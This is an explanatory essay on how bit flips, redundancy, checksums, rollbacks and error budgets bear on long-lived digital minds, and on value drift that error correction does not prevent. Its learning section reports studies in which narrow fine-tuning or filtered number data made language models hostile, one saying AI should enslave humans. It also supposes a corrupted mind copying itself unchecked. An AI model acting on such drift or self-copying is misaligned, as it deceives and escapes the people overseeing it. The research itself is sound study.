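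Engineers might still choose analog chips for a mind because they could use less energy. Such a mind would have to rely on the protections a brain has, such as sharing each job among many neurons and constantly maintaining their connections. A brain-like chip that communicates in spikes can be better protected if it is digital and a common clock synchronizes its neurons. If each neuron fires whenever its own circuit is ready, tiny differences in timing will soon make two working chips produce different results.

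### Checksums

Voting among three copies triples the work. Two copies are enough if the computer repeats any step on which they disagree, but this still doubles the work. A checksum can catch many errors with much less extra work. Artificial neural networks spend most of their time multiplying tables of numbers by lists of numbers, and the sum of each result can be checked against a total computed separately. An emulation would do similar calculations to add up each neuron's inputs.

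Suppose a table has the rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and the computer multiplies it by the list (5, 6):

1 × 5 + 2 × 6 = 17

3 × 5 + 4 × 6 = 39

The result is (17, 39). The columns of the table add up to 4 and 6, and multiplying these totals by the same list gives

4 × 5 + 6 × 6 = 56,

which is also 17 + 39. In binary, 39 is 100111. If the first bit flips, it becomes 000111, or 7. The results then add up to 24 instead of 56, and the computer knows that it has to repeat the calculation.

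For a table with 4,096 rows and columns, the main calculation takes about 17 million multiplications, and the check takes 4,096 more if the computer already has the column totals. But a checksum can miss errors that cancel out. If two results are 17 and 39 and the bit worth 4 flips in both, they become 21 and 35, which still add up to 56. A checksum also can't detect errors that were already in the table when the computer added up its columns.

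Rounding is a more serious difficulty. In floating-point arithmetic the two totals differ slightly even when nothing is wrong, so the program has to tolerate small differences and can miss small errors. Khosla measured these differences in 20,000 fault-free multiplications of large tables in the bfloat16 format and used them to calculate a threshold that should give about one false alarm per million multiplications. The check then caught 304 of 400 flips in the exponent (76%, below the 90% target he had set beforehand) and none of 600 in the lowest fraction bits. At first, his analysis also missed some of the largest errors, because they produced differences that were not finite numbers and the program's test for "above the threshold" came out false.

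Real faults may be harder to catch than these artificial ones. Khosla reports that when Ma and colleagues tried a checksum on their 15 defective machines, it flagged no errors on 14, apparently because the errors were too small. The test was perhaps a little unfair to the checksum, since three of the machines had also made no mistakes when compared with a healthy one.

Some engineers deliberately ignore small errors. In *ReaLM*, Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2025) designed a circuit for language models that multiply whole numbers, for which the checksum is exact. The circuit estimates the size and frequency of errors and repeats the calculation only if they are likely to affect the model. Errors matter most just before a step that rescales a whole list of numbers by its average and spread, because one huge value distorts all the others. In simulations of a chip running at low voltage to save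 energy, errors in one part of a model raised its perplexity by 18.54 without protection and by 0.29 with it. The circuit added 1.42% to the chip's area and 1.79% to its power use.

Applying this approach to a mind requires caution, because Xie and colleagues chose their limits to protect perplexity and accuracy. Errors that hardly affect a mind's abilities might still affect its values, as rounding did in Liu and colleagues' chat model. The mind's keepers would have to set the limits by testing its choices as well as its skills.

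Other designs check several steps at once, or check only part of the work. *Custom Algorithm-based Fault Tolerance for Attention Layers in Transformers* (Titopoulos, Alexandridis and Dimitrakopoulos, 2025) presents a single checksum that covers a whole attention layer, the part of a language model that combines information from different words. Huang and colleagues propose checking only selected layers, since later layers often dilute an error. They note that checksums also require extra memory access, which already limits the speed of language models.

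Xia and colleagues combine several methods to protect training from hardware errors. They run the calculations with the least noticeable but most lasting errors twice and compare fingerprints of the results. For other calculations, the program checks whether one processor's numbers suddenly grow or shrink compared with those of other processors doing the same job. To protect the gradients, the program uses the fact that flipping an exponent bit from 0 to 1 makes a number larger, while flipping it from 1 to 0 makes it smaller. It multiplies all the gradients by a power of two that turns more of the dangerous exponent bits into 1s, so a flip is more likely to shrink a gradient than to enlarge it. With these methods, training stayed close to normal even with frequent errors that made unprotected training fail.

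| Method | Extra cost | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Three copies that vote | About 200% more work | An error that two copies share |
| Two copies, with repetition when they differ | About 100% more work | An error that both copies share |
| Xia and colleagues' mixture | 1.65% to 6.76% more running time | Small errors in parts it runs only once |
| Titopoulos and colleagues' checksum | 5.3% more chip area, under 1.9% more energy | Errors that cancel out |
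| Xie and colleagues' checksum | 1.42% more chip area, 1.79% more power | Errors it treats as harmless |

### Checkpoints and what a rollback erases

Once a check has found an error, the computer needs a correct state to continue from. With three copies that vote, it has one immediately and can replace the faulty copy's state with the majority's. Two copies or a checksum reveal only that something is wrong, so the computer has to return to a checkpoint (a rollback) and repeat the work, much as Altenbernd and colleagues repeated suspicious training steps.

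If the program is deterministic, the woman need not lose any experience in a short rollback. Her keepers can record everything that reaches her senses, go back to the checkpoint and replay the recording. With the same input and the same random numbers, she has the same thoughts again, without the error. If her senses supplied 10 megabytes a second, a day's recording would take up less than a terabyte, compared with 8,000 terabytes for the emulation itself.

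This works only if the keepers notice the error before it affects what she does. Suppose they discover on Friday that a processor has been miscalculating since Monday. They can restore Sunday night's checkpoint and replay the week, but the corrected woman may say something different on Monday afternoon, and the recorded replies will no longer fit the conversation. From then on, the keepers have no record of how the world would have responded to her. They must either leave the error's effects in place or erase most of a week. In that week she may have learned a skill, made a promise or changed her mind about something for good reasons, and she would forget all of it while her friends still remembered. Resetting a mind also raises ethical problems even if the technique works perfectly.

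Checkpoints should be frequent, but the keepers need to hold on to old ones, because any checkpoint made after an undetected error includes that error's effects. If 14,000 machines each saved their share of the emulation at a gigabyte a second, a full checkpoint would take about ten minutes. To limit storage, the keepers could save one every hour and gradually thin out the older ones.

Restoring only the damaged part might preserve more of her recent experience. *BitFlipScope* (Karamat, Saif and Chamon, 2025) does this for language models, partly because moving a whole model is slow and a checkpoint can itself contain errors. It runs the damaged model alongside a clean one, finds where their internal activity begins to differ, compares fingerprints of the weights only in that region, and replaces the wrong weights. The method suits models with fixed weights. In a mind that had been learning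 since its last checkpoint, most of the differences would be memories, and replacing a whole region would erase some of them along with the error.

### Heat, size and speed

Error correction also unavoidably produces some heat. Sandberg (1999) explains in *The Physics of Information Processing Superobjects* that a computer could in principle do most of its work without producing heat if it never erased information. Correcting errors erases information because it turns several possible wrong states into the same right one and leaves no record of which error occurred. Erasing a bit at temperature T releases at least kT ln 2 of heat, where k is Boltzmann's constant. At room temperature this is 2.9 × 10<sup>−21</sup> joules.

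The physical minimum is very small. Correcting 960,000 flips a day in the woman's emulation for five hundred years would have to release only about 5 × 10<sup>−10</sup> joules, enough to lift a one-milligram grain of sand by a twentieth of a millimetre. Real computers use far more energy, mainly to do the calculations and run the extra copies. The minimum would matter only for enormous machines that produced almost no other heat.

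In such a machine, heat itself would cause errors by occasionally knocking a bit over the energy barrier that separates 0 from 1. If the barrier has height E and the machine holds n bits, Sandberg's formula for the heat from corrections is

heat ∝ n × kT ln 2 × e<sup>−E/kT</sup>.

The last factor dominates. For a barrier of 10<sup>−19</sup> joules, roughly the strength of a molecular bond, this factor is about 3 × 10<sup>−11</sup> at 300 kelvin (close to room temperature) and about 10<sup>−21</sup> at 150 kelvin. Halving the temperature squares the factor, so a cold mind would have far fewer of these errors.

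But cooling doesn't prevent errors from cosmic rays or software bugs. When Sandberg included a constant rate of such errors, the largest possible machine was no longer the coldest. A cold surface radiates heat slowly, so below a certain temperature, further cooling makes it harder to remove the heat from correcting these errors. Today's computers are far from these limits, and cooling them would not repair a loose connection or a badly made circuit.

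Redundancy takes up space that a mind could use for more memories or thoughts. Sandberg (1997), in *Galaxy brain problem*, compared a memory that holds two copies of every item with one that holds twice as many items without backups. The memory with backups is worth more in the long run if an item is more likely to survive than to fail, but the one without backups is worth more over a short life.

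Dave Bacon, a researcher in quantum computing, takes this idea much further in *Error correcting aliens* (2014). To live longer, a being has to protect itself against one cause of death after another, and each protection needs more parts and more time. Bacon conjectures that very long-lived minds would therefore be large and extremely slow. People might have failed to notice intelligent aliens because a single step of the aliens' thinking would take longer than a human lifetime.

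The mathematics of voting gives little reason to run a mind so slowly. In the example with 14,000 GPUs, extending the woman's life from five hundred years to a billion would raise the expected number of wrong votes to about 130 with three copies, but five copies would bring it far below one. The copies run at the same time, so adding two more would hardly slow her down, apart from the time taken by the vote itself.

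Distance could slow a mind much more. Light travels 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so copies that vote after every millisecond of simulated time must be within 300 kilometres of each other for the mind to run at natural speed. With copies on Earth and Mars, each vote would take at least three minutes, and an hour of the woman's experience would take 20 years. She could avoid this by having several copies vote in one building and sending checkpoints to Mars. If the building were destroyed, she would lose only what she had experienced after the last checkpoint to reach Mars.

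## What error rates a long-lived mind could tolerate

Operators can make errors in a digital mind rarer by adding copies and checks, so they have to decide what error rate to accept. Scattered errors change the mind's values only if there are a great many of them, but a single flip in a critical bit can do serious damage. An error budget therefore needs one limit for scattered errors and another for flips in critical bits.

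### A budget with two limits

Take a petabyte of data, or 8 × 10<sup>15</sup> bits, which is within the range of estimates for a human brain. Suppose that bits flip at the Barcelona rate and nobody corrects them. Spread-out damage is the share of bits that have flipped. If each bit flips r times a day on average, the share after T days is roughly

D = rT.

Critical damage is the expected number of flips in critical bits. If there are B bits and a share c of them is critical, it is

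K = BcrT.

Nobody knows the value of c for a brain. The table assumes that one bit in a billion is critical, or 8 million bits in the petabyte.

| Lifespan | Average flips per bit | Expected critical flips |
|---|---|---|
| 80 years | 4 × 10<sup>−7</sup> | 3.5 |
| 500 years | 3 × 10<sup>−6</sup> | 22 |
| 10,000 years | 5 × 10<sup>−5</sup> | 440 |
| A billion years | 5.5 | 44 million |

After a billion years, practically nothing of the person is left, but over shorter lives the spread-out damage is slight. The small language model OPT-125M usually kept working with 3 × 10<sup>−4</sup> of its bits wrong. Living brains replace their connections far faster than these errors build up, though brains also maintain their connections. If a mind can tolerate at most 3 × 10<sup>−4</sup> of its bits being wrong, the petabyte would reach that limit after about 55,000 years.

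On these assumptions, critical damage comes much sooner. The first critical flip would occur after 23 years on average, and the chance of getting through 80 years without one is only about 3%. Critical damage is therefore the tighter limit for a life of 80, 500 or 10,000 years. Over a billion years, a mind without error correction would exceed both limits.

Hardware with a lower error rate would postpone both limits by the same factor, so which comes first depends on the number of critical bits. With fewer than about 3,300 critical bits in the whole petabyte (1 divided by 3 × 10<sup>−4</sup>), the mind would reach the limit for spread-out damage before its first expected critical flip.

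### How many bits are critical

The assumed share of one in a billion could easily be wrong by a factor of a thousand or more.

| Share of bits that are critical | Expected critical flips in 80 years | Average wait for the first |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 32 | 110 million | 23 seconds |
| 1 in 4 million | 880 | 33 days |
| 1 in a billion | 3.5 | 23 years |
| 1 in a trillion | 0.0035 | 23,000 years |

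The first row counts the highest exponent bits, two of the 64 that would store each connection. Range checks would make nearly all flips in these bits harmless, so the critical share depends partly on design.

The second row uses the estimate for OPT-125M. This estimate may not carry over to a brain, because the experiment counted a bit as critical if flipping it ruined the model's ability to predict text. That test would miss a bit that changed a person's values but not her abilities.

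If the keepers knew which bits were critical, they could protect those bits and worry less about the rest. Eight million bits fit into one megabyte, and storing even a thousand copies would cost almost nothing. But finding the critical bits would be hard. Flipping each bit of the petabyte in turn and testing the mind for one second each time would take 250 million years. Learning could also make a harmless bit critical after the test.

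### Tolerable rates by lifespan

Suppose the keepers accept a 1% chance of a critical flip over the mind's whole life, and again assume that one bit in a billion is critical. The highest rates they could tolerate, in flips per bit per day, are then:

| Lifespan | Limit for spread-out damage | Limit for critical damage |
|---|---|---|
| 80 years | 1 × 10<sup>−8</sup> | 4 × 10<sup>−14</sup> |
| 500 years | 2 × 10<sup>−9</sup> | 7 × 10<sup>−15</sup> |
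| 10,000 years | 8 × 10<sup>−11</sup> | 3 × 10<sup>−16</sup> |
| A million years | 8 × 10<sup>−13</sup> | 3 × 10<sup>−18</sup> |
| A billion years | 8 × 10<sup>−16</sup> | 3 × 10<sup>−21</sup> |

The error rate of Barcelona's uncorrected memory, 1.5 × 10<sup>−11</sup>, is low enough to limit spread-out damage for 10,000 years. For critical damage, it is about 350 times too high even for a life of 80 years, while MareNostrum 3's rate of uncorrected errors, about 1 × 10<sup>−16</sup>, would be low enough for 10,000 years but not for a million.

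Three copies with a daily majority vote would lose about 7 × 10<sup>−22</sup> of their bits per day if bit flips are independent. That rate meets the limit for a billion years, although keeping every bit of a petabyte intact for that long takes five copies. A mind that can tolerate scattered errors needs less redundancy than a perfect archive, but the saving depends on the assumed share of critical bits. If one bit in 4 million were critical, three copies would leave a 39% chance of a critical error in a billion years, and the mind would need five.

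Error rates also vary with solar activity. On 11 November 2025, a solar eruption raised radiation at the altitude of airliners to nearly ten times its normal level. *Single Event Upset*, an article from the Belgian space weather centre STCE, cites an estimate of about 60 errors per hour per gigabyte of aircraft memory at the peak. At that rate, a petabyte of memory without error correction would have had 60 million bit flips in an hour, as many as in 500 days at the Barcelona rate. A storm in 1956 was a hundred times as intense, according to the University of Surrey's *Expert comment* (2025), and even larger storms happen every 1,000 to 10,000 years. The atmosphere shields computers on the ground from most of this radiation, but a mind in an aircraft or in orbit that hoped to live for 10,000 years would need enough protection to withstand the largest storms.

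### Many minds, fast minds and powerful minds

An error that is rare in one machine will happen regularly across enough machines. Brazil gives the example of graphics processors in self-driving cars. If each processor had one error every 3.2 years, 10 million cars would have more than 350 errors an hour. If a billion digital people each had a 1% chance of a critical flip in 80 years, about 10 million of them would have one. To expect fewer than one case in the whole population, the error rate would have to fall by another factor of ten million, to about 4 × 10<sup>−21</sup> per bit per day.

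A mind run at a thousand times natural speed would have fewer memory flips for each year it experienced, because memory cells flip at the same rate however fast the mind thinks. But it would do a thousand times as many calculations per day. At the beam-test rate, the emulation on 14,000 GPUs would have an error about every two hours. If running it a thousand times faster took a thousand times as many processors, it would have one about every seven seconds. The mind would also live through almost three years between daily repairs, long enough to act on a corrupted value or learn from it. Its operators would need to check its calculations more strictly and repair its memory more often.

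The acceptable risk also depends on what the mind controls. If an emulated librarian stops caring about other people, her friends and colleagues suffer, and someone will probably notice. If a mind that commands an army changes in the same way, it could do irreversible harm before anyone intervenes. A 1% lifetime chance of such a change might be tolerable for the librarian, but accepting it for the commander would be reckless.

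### The standard for aircraft

Aviation has a numerical standard for failures that must almost never happen. The general goal is less than one accident due to system failures in 10 million flight hours, according to the International Federation of Airworthiness. A large aircraft may have about 100 possible failures that could each cause a fatal accident, so each is allowed at most once in a billion hours, or 10<sup>−9</sup> per hour. The training company Sassofia (2024) notes that the European rules allow less severe failures to be more likely. Engineers must also assume that any single part could fail during any flight, however improbable that is, and design the aircraft so that no single failure would bring it down.

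These limits apply to an average flight hour, but regulators have the whole fleet in mind. Sassofia describes an "extremely improbable" failure as one that nobody expects to happen during the entire operating life of all aircraft of one type.

If a mind had one possible catastrophic failure, with a rate of 10<sup>−9</sup> per hour, its chance of suffering that failure would be 0.07% over 80 years of continuous operation. The chance would rise to 0.4% over 500 years and about 8% over 10,000 years. With 100 such possible failures, the risk of at least one would already be 7% after 80 years. Standards strict enough for an aircraft would therefore not be strict enough for a mind that lived much longer than people do.

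The uncorrected petabyte would not meet even this standard. If one bit in a billion were critical, it would have about five critical flips per million hours, or 5,000 times the limit for a single catastrophic failure. Restarting an aircraft's computers clears many of their faults, because they reload their programs and start with fresh data, but a learning mind carries its changed parameters, including any errors, through a restart.

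### The Qantas dive of 2008

On 7 October 2008, the Airbus A330 flying Qantas flight 72 suddenly pitched down while cruising at 37,000 feet, throwing unbelted passengers against the ceiling. At least 119 people were injured, 12 of them seriously. Investigators did not establish that a bit flip occurred, although the case is a standard example of a dangerous one.

*In-flight upset* (2011), the Australian Transport Safety Bureau's final report, explains what went wrong. The aircraft had three units that measured its movement through the air, including the angle at which the air met the wings. One unit began to send brief false values, probably because its processor attached the label of one measurement to the number from another. The other two worked normally throughout the flight.

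The flight computers compared all three units but normally used the average of the first two. If one of these two differed too much from the others, the computers used a remembered value for 1.2 seconds and then accepted the next reading, so a second false value that arrived 1.2 seconds after the first could get through. When one did, the computers pushed the nose down. Redundancy failed even though two of the three units were right, because the software did not take a simple majority vote.

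The cause of the false values remains unknown. The ATSB considered software bugs, corrupted software, broken hardware, temperature, vibration and electromagnetic interference, and found each unlikely. It did not have enough evidence to decide whether a particle had struck the processor. The affected units had no error-correcting codes in their processor module, and tests had shown that similar memory chips were vulnerable to particles. But the ATSB found that radiation was normal for the place and altitude, and earlier neutron-beam tests of this type of unit had not produced any false values. An expert recommended testing the affected units with a wider range of neutron energies, but the manufacturers did not think it worthwhile.

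The same unit had shown the same fault in 2006, and a second unit showed it in December 2008. These were the only three cases in 128 million hours of operation. Random particle strikes would be very unlikely to cause the same rare fault twice in one unit, so the ATSB thought a few units probably had a hardware weakness that some rare event could trigger. The final report supports neither Brazil's claim that investigators blamed a bit flip nor the STCE article's claim that they considered one extremely unlikely.

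### The Airbus recall of 2025

On 30 October 2025 a JetBlue Airbus A320 pitched down for a few seconds at 35,000 feet and lost about 100 feet of altitude. Four flight attendants and 18 passengers had minor injuries. Four weeks later Airbus (2025) announced that intense solar radiation may corrupt data that the flight controls need. It recalled about 6,000 aircraft, roughly half of the A320 family in service. TRT World's *Airbus races to restore fleet after record recall over software flaw* reports that most of them only had to go back to an earlier version of the software, and describes the link to the JetBlue flight as possible but unproven.

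The sun is an unlikely cause. Radiation researchers at the University of Surrey pointed out that the aircraft would have met only normal levels of radiation that day. The storm of 11 November came almost two weeks later. A cosmic ray from outside the solar system could still have flipped a bit. According to the STCE article, this is the most plausible cause because Airbus used a simulator to rule out the other scenarios it examined.

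Official accounts are more cautious. The investigation summary on the independent website NTSB Reports (2025) lists a concern with the design of the flight computer's software as a possible contributing factor. The FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; Airbus SAS Airplanes* (2026), the US regulator's order to fix the aircraft, mentions only a malfunction of that computer, which could at worst overload the aircraft's structure. Neither mentions radiation. BEA's *Incident to the Airbus A320 registered N605JB operated by JetBlue on 30/10/2025*, a preliminary notice from the French investigators, says the dive probably happened as control switched from one flight computer to another.

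Daniels (2026) noted in *Are software upsets really a cosmic mystery?* that the US investigation was still under way that spring. Daniels guessed that the new software may have included a function that the other computers did not cross-check, and that it may not have kept spare copies of critical data. Daniels had worked on the landing gear software of the Airbus A380, which stored all critical data three times. One copy had its 0s and 1s swapped, so a fault that forced many bits to the same value could not corrupt all three copies in the same way.

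If Airbus is right, the flight computers became dangerous without any change in the hardware or the radiation, because new software made some previously harmless bits critical. Any update to an engineered mind could do the same, so its maintainers would have to re-estimate the share of its bits that are critical each time.

Albright (2024), a pilot, suspects that manufacturers blame bit flips when they can't find a bug. In 2007, a programming error caused navigation and communications to fail on six F-22 fighters as they crossed the International Date Line. If nobody had found the error, a cosmic ray might have seemed a reasonable explanation. Incidents are therefore a poor basis for estimating how often bit flips do serious harm, because some supposed flips were probably bugs and some real flips must have been recorded as unexplained glitches.

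### Long space missions

The two Voyager probes, which NASA launched in 1977, show that a computer can survive decades of bit flips if somebody can repair it. In 2010, Voyager 2 began sending unreadable data from near the edge of the solar system. Albright recounts that engineers traced the problem to one flipped bit, although radio signals took about 13 hours each way. They reset the bit, and the data became readable again.

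When Voyager 1 began sending unreadable data in late 2023, engineers also considered a bit flip, but the cause was a failed memory chip that held part of the program. They moved the chip's code to other parts of the memory.

These repairs worked because the engineers knew exactly what the memory should contain and the probe did nothing important while it waited. A digital mind on a similar journey would have to carry its own reference copy and repair system, and it would keep thinking with the damaged data until the repair was complete.

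### Copies of copies

The error budget so far applies to each mind separately, but a digital mind could also copy itself. Any uncorrected errors would then pass to the copy, which would add its own. Suppose each mind in a line lives for 80 years and then copies itself without checking for errors. After 125 generations, the latest mind has as much damage as a single mind that has run for 10,000 years. If every mind makes two copies, an error in one of the first two copies ends up in half of all their descendants.

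The chemist Manfred Eigen showed in 1971 that there is a limit to how much information natural selection can preserve in this situation. Suppose a message has L bits that matter and copying changes each with probability u. The chance that a copy is perfect is about e<sup>−uL</sup>. If intact versions leave σ times as many copies as damaged ones, the intact version can hold its own only if σe<sup>−uL</sup> is greater than 1, which means

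u < ln σ / L.

Above this error threshold, copying errors damage the original message faster than selection can preserve it, and it disappears from the population. *The Error Correction Recursion Problem* (2026) applies Eigen's idea to machines that build copies of themselves. It distinguishes errors in information, which codes can correct, from errors in physical parts, which require measurement and quality control.

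Digital minds can easily meet this threshold. If intact minds leave twice as many copies as damaged ones, u has to stay below about 9 × 10<sup>−8</sup> when 8 million bits matter and below about 9 × 10<sup>−17</sup> when all the bits of the petabyte matter. A computer can keep u far below both limits by comparing a fingerprint of the new copy with one of the original and copying again if they differ.

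The formula is less reassuring about values, because it assumes that selection favours the original. A mind that has become less honest or less kind may copy itself just as often as before, in which case selection would not remove the error. It might even copy itself more often. If an error weakened the woman's reluctance to make copies of herself, and each altered copy left 10% more copies than an intact one, the altered version could grow from one in a million to half the population in about 145 generations. Such errors would be extremely rare among random flips, but only one needs to occur, and a large population gives it many chances.

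Keepers could avoid inherited errors by making every copy from the same protected master, but each new mind would lack everything its predecessor had learned since the keepers made the master. To pass on that learning, they would have to copy a mind that has changed, and its fingerprint would not show whether learning or errors caused the changes.

### Probes that wear out

Copying can fail even when the data remains perfect. *Why is there no von Neumann probe on Ceres?* (Kowald, 2016) considers spacecraft that land on an asteroid, build copies of themselves and send them to other stars. Such probes could spread through the galaxy in a few million years, but nobody has found one in the solar system. Kowald's explanation is that slightly inaccurate machines build slightly worse ones, which are even less accurate in their work.

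The idea comes from research on cells rather than from Eigen's threshold. Cells make proteins with ribosomes, which are partly protein themselves, so faulty ribosomes can produce faultier ones. In models from the 1970s, the error rate settles at a stable level if the ribosomes are accurate enough. Otherwise it rises in each generation until the cell can no longer make working proteins.

Kowald illustrates the second outcome with a simple model in which a probe of generation n works at a level of

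S(n) = q<sup>n</sup>.

With q = 0.95, each generation of probes loses 5% of its function. Worse probes take longer to build their successors, and those below 10% function can't build any. The probes cover the first 100 light years in 29,000 years and the next 100 in 114,000, and they never get beyond 225 light years. The model assumes a loss in every generation, so it does not prove that decline is inevitable. Kowald accepts that engineers could build probes accurate enough to avoid it, but argues that they would not want to. Extra accuracy takes time and equipment, and the benefits would come thousands of years after the engineers had died.

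A civilisation of digital minds might reason differently, because its engineers could expect to be alive when their probes failed. It would also have a stronger reason to keep its factories accurate. If each generation of machines made slightly worse memory chips, the rate of bit flips would slowly rise until the original number of copies was no longer enough.

### Would anyone pay for redundancy?

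The plan for keeping a petabyte safe for a billion years takes 25 petabytes of storage. In the online discussion where this figure originated, a reader asked whether a civilisation that used 24/25 of its storage for redundancy could compete with rivals that did not. The reader also asked whether a civilisation without rivals might accept some value drift in exchange for, say, ten times as much usable storage.

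Industry often settles for less than maximum reliability. Brazil reports that doubling or tripling every bit would be prohibitively expensive for supercomputers, so their operators rely on error-correcting codes and checkpoints instead. Airlines do without radiation-hardened chips, according to Daniels, because the chips are bigger, heavier and slower and use more power.

Small amounts of spending on redundancy can also add up under competition. Suppose two civilisations grow by 5% a year if they invest everything, and one spends 1% of its resources on redundancy, which cuts its growth to 4.95%. After 500 years the other is about 27% richer, and after 10,000 years it is more than a hundred times richer. No civilisation could grow that fast for that long, so the example exaggerates the effect, but it shows why a long-lived agent would feel some pressure to economise.

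The reply in the discussion was that only a few files need this much protection. If every bit a civilisation produced took up 25 bits of storage, the burden would be heavy. If it protected only the minds of a few decision-makers, and they made up a millionth of its data, the 24 extra copies would add 0.0024% to its original storage. The total overhead would be somewhat higher, because those minds would also need processors that check each other's work, but it would still be tiny. The 25-fold figure is also rather high, since error-correcting codes need less space than whole copies.

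Redundancy could even be a competitive advantage. The same reply compared value drift to cancer, which rarely helps an animal to survive. Random errors might split a civilisation into quarrelling factions that a united rival could conquer, rather than turn the whole civilisation towards a new goal. Even civilisations that cared nothing for their original values would then still try to prevent errors. This argument works best for errors that cause conflict or incompetence. It gives no reason to correct an error that makes a civilisation more ruthless and more effective.

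If an agent has no rivals, the choice depends on its values. An agent with limited wants would already have plenty and could easily spare the resources to guard against disaster. One that always wants more has a harder choice. If ten times the storage were permanently worth ten times as much to it, it would gain on average by accepting the storage even at an 89% risk of losing everything it valued. But according to the reply, most of the resources it could ever gain lie in distant space, far in the future, and drifting early would forfeit all of these for a temporary increase in storage. An agent that strongly preferred the near future, or did not mind the most likely kinds of drift, might still take the risk.

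A civilisation would seldom have to make this trade for its leaders, since so few minds would need the strongest protection. Ordinary digital people would be in a weaker position, because protecting all of them to the same standard could take up a large share of the storage, and a change in one person's values would hardly affect anyone in power. The woman in the computer might have to pay for her own extra copies, or depend on a law like the ones that make airlines pay for theirs.

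## Changes in values that error correction does not prevent

A digital mind's values could still change even if it had every protection, including five copies of its data, daily repairs and a vote after each step of calculation. As *AGI and Lock-in* acknowledges, correct processing can itself alter what a mind wants. A vote compares the copies with each other, and a checksum compares the data with what the computer last wrote, so neither would show that the mind's values differ from those it held ten years ago.

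### Learning

Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026), in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, gave OpenAI's GPT-4o extra training on 6,000 programming tasks. Each example answer contained code with a security hole and didn't mention it. The model learned to write insecure code more than 80% of the time. It also began to give harmful or hostile answers to questions unrelated to programming, for example saying that AI should enslave humans. On a set of such questions, 20% of its answers were harmful or hostile, compared with none before the training. For the newer GPT-4.1, the share was about 50%.

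This change could have happened without a hardware error. If three machines had run the same training deterministically and voted on every step, all three would have produced the same altered weights, so voting would not have detected the change.

Training on the same insecure code had no similar effect when the user in the examples asked for it, for instance to teach a lesson on security. Betley and colleagues suspect that the effect depends on the intention the answers seem to express. If so, the people who maintain a digital mind could not tell from a skill alone whether learning it would be safe.

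Screening the material may not be enough either. In *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, researchers had a model with this kind of training generate sequences of numbers. They removed every sequence containing any of 34 numbers with bad associations, such as 666. Training on the remaining sequences could still make another model misaligned.

*An Emergent Mirage* (2026) gives a reason for caution about such results. Narrow training did make models misaligned in its experiments, but the effect depended heavily on minor properties of the examples. A few good examples seemed to correct a misaligned model almost at once, but the researchers found that this was largely due to the length of the answers. After they evened out the lengths, they could push models back and forth between good and bad behaviour. Misalignment from narrow training may therefore be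 shallower than a person's change of heart. This is only partly reassuring, because a change that depends on such details is hard to predict.

An emulated person would presumably learn as people do. People can learn to pick locks without becoming more willing to steal, but experience also changes their values, and someone emulated for five hundred years would have far more experience than anyone has had so far.

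### Concepts that change their meaning

Most goals refer to other concepts, and a concept can change while the words stay the same. Suppose a doctor vows never to let a patient die. After a century as a program, she comes to believe that a patient with a stored brain scan is not dead when the body dies, so she lets some bodies die that she would once have tried to save. Every copy of the vow is still intact, and storing her values in a separate file would not have prevented the change.

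An agent has more difficulty when its goal refers to something that its new picture of the world does not contain. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) calls this an ontological crisis. Its example is an agent that knows classical physics and whose goal is to keep a region at a certain temperature, defined by the movement of atoms. If the agent switches to quantum physics, its new model may not include atoms as distinct objects, and it has to work out what its goal now means.

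de Blanc proposes to translate the goal by matching the new model to the old one. In a small test, an agent believes that it is in a corridor with four squares and wants to stand at the right end. It can see only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Then it learns that there are five squares. A program looks for the translation with which each model best predicts the moves and observations of the other. The value of a new square s is then

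U′(s) = φ<sub>1</sub>(s)U(1) + φ<sub>2</sub>(s)U(2) + φ<sub>3</sub>(s)U(3) + φ<sub>4</sub>(s)U(4),

where U(1) to U(4) are the values of the old squares, and φ<sub>1</sub>(s) is the probability that s corresponds to old square 1, and so on. The program matched the right end of the new corridor to the right end of the old one, so the agent still wants to stand there, as most people would expect.

The program matched the new middle square to each of the two old middle squares with a probability of about one half. If the agent had wanted to stand on the second square from the left, it would now count the middle square as half a success, although nobody gave it that goal. The program found different solutions depending on where it started, and de Blanc reports the best of ten runs. The method works only for simple models and takes too much computation for large ones. Even where it works, it can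 show only that a translation fits well, which does not settle what the agent ought to want.

### Ageing

A faithful emulation of a brain might also age, and its goals could change with age as people's do. *AGI and Lock-in* lists needless drift among the drawbacks of using emulated humans to preserve values. If the program simulates the death of neurons, deleting a neuron is a correct step, and every copy will delete the same one. At the human rate of loss, the woman's cortex would lose nearly three quarters of its neurons in five centuries.

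The builders of a brain emulation could leave out cell death, and *AGI and Lock-in* suggests that people might modify emulations to drift less. Deciding where to stop is harder, because hormones and tiredness also influence what people want, and some of the processes that alter a brain's connections also maintain its memories. If the builders switch off too much, they will change the emulation's character themselves.

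### Bugs and new hardware

A software bug can make a computer do the wrong thing even when its hardware works correctly. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three bugs that made the company's Claude models give worse answers in August and early September 2025. One sent some requests to servers set up for a different purpose, affecting 0.8% of requests to one model at first and 16% in the worst hour. Another occasionally made very unlikely tokens likely, so a few people who asked a question in English may have seen a Thai word in the answer.

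The third bug was in how Claude ranks possible next tokens by probability. Some parts of the calculation used 16-bit numbers and others used 32-bit numbers, so they sometimes gave different results for which token was most probable, and that token was dropped. Engineers worked around the problem in December 2024. The following August they corrected the mismatch and removed the workaround, which exposed a deeper fault in a shortcut for finding the most probable tokens. The shortcut sometimes returned completely wrong results, depending on unrelated details such as whether debugging tools were on.

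Anthropic's usual tests did not catch the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from a single mistake. The bugs lowered the quality of the answers, but there is no sign that they changed the models' values. Claude, however, did not learn from its bad answers. A mind that kept learning while such a bug was active could have stored what it learned from its bad answers, and scrubbing would then have preserved it.

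A digital mind that runs for five hundred years will also have to move to new machines many times. Suppose a new format can store a connection's strength only in steps of 0.25. A strength of 0.3 becomes 0.25, the computer calculates new checksums from the converted data, and from then on all the copies agree on 0.25. Rounding can be harmful, as it was in Liu and colleagues' chat model.

The keepers could avoid conversion by having each new machine reproduce the old one's arithmetic exactly. The woman would then run more slowly than the new hardware allowed, and she would keep the old machine's bugs.

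### The original as a judge

If comparing bits cannot reveal these changes, operators can compare the mind's decisions with those of an earlier version. *AGI and Lock-in* proposes storing the original and starting a fresh copy whenever a decision is important or the right choice is unclear. The fresh copy has had no time to drift. It receives only the information it needs and takes no further part after giving its judgment.

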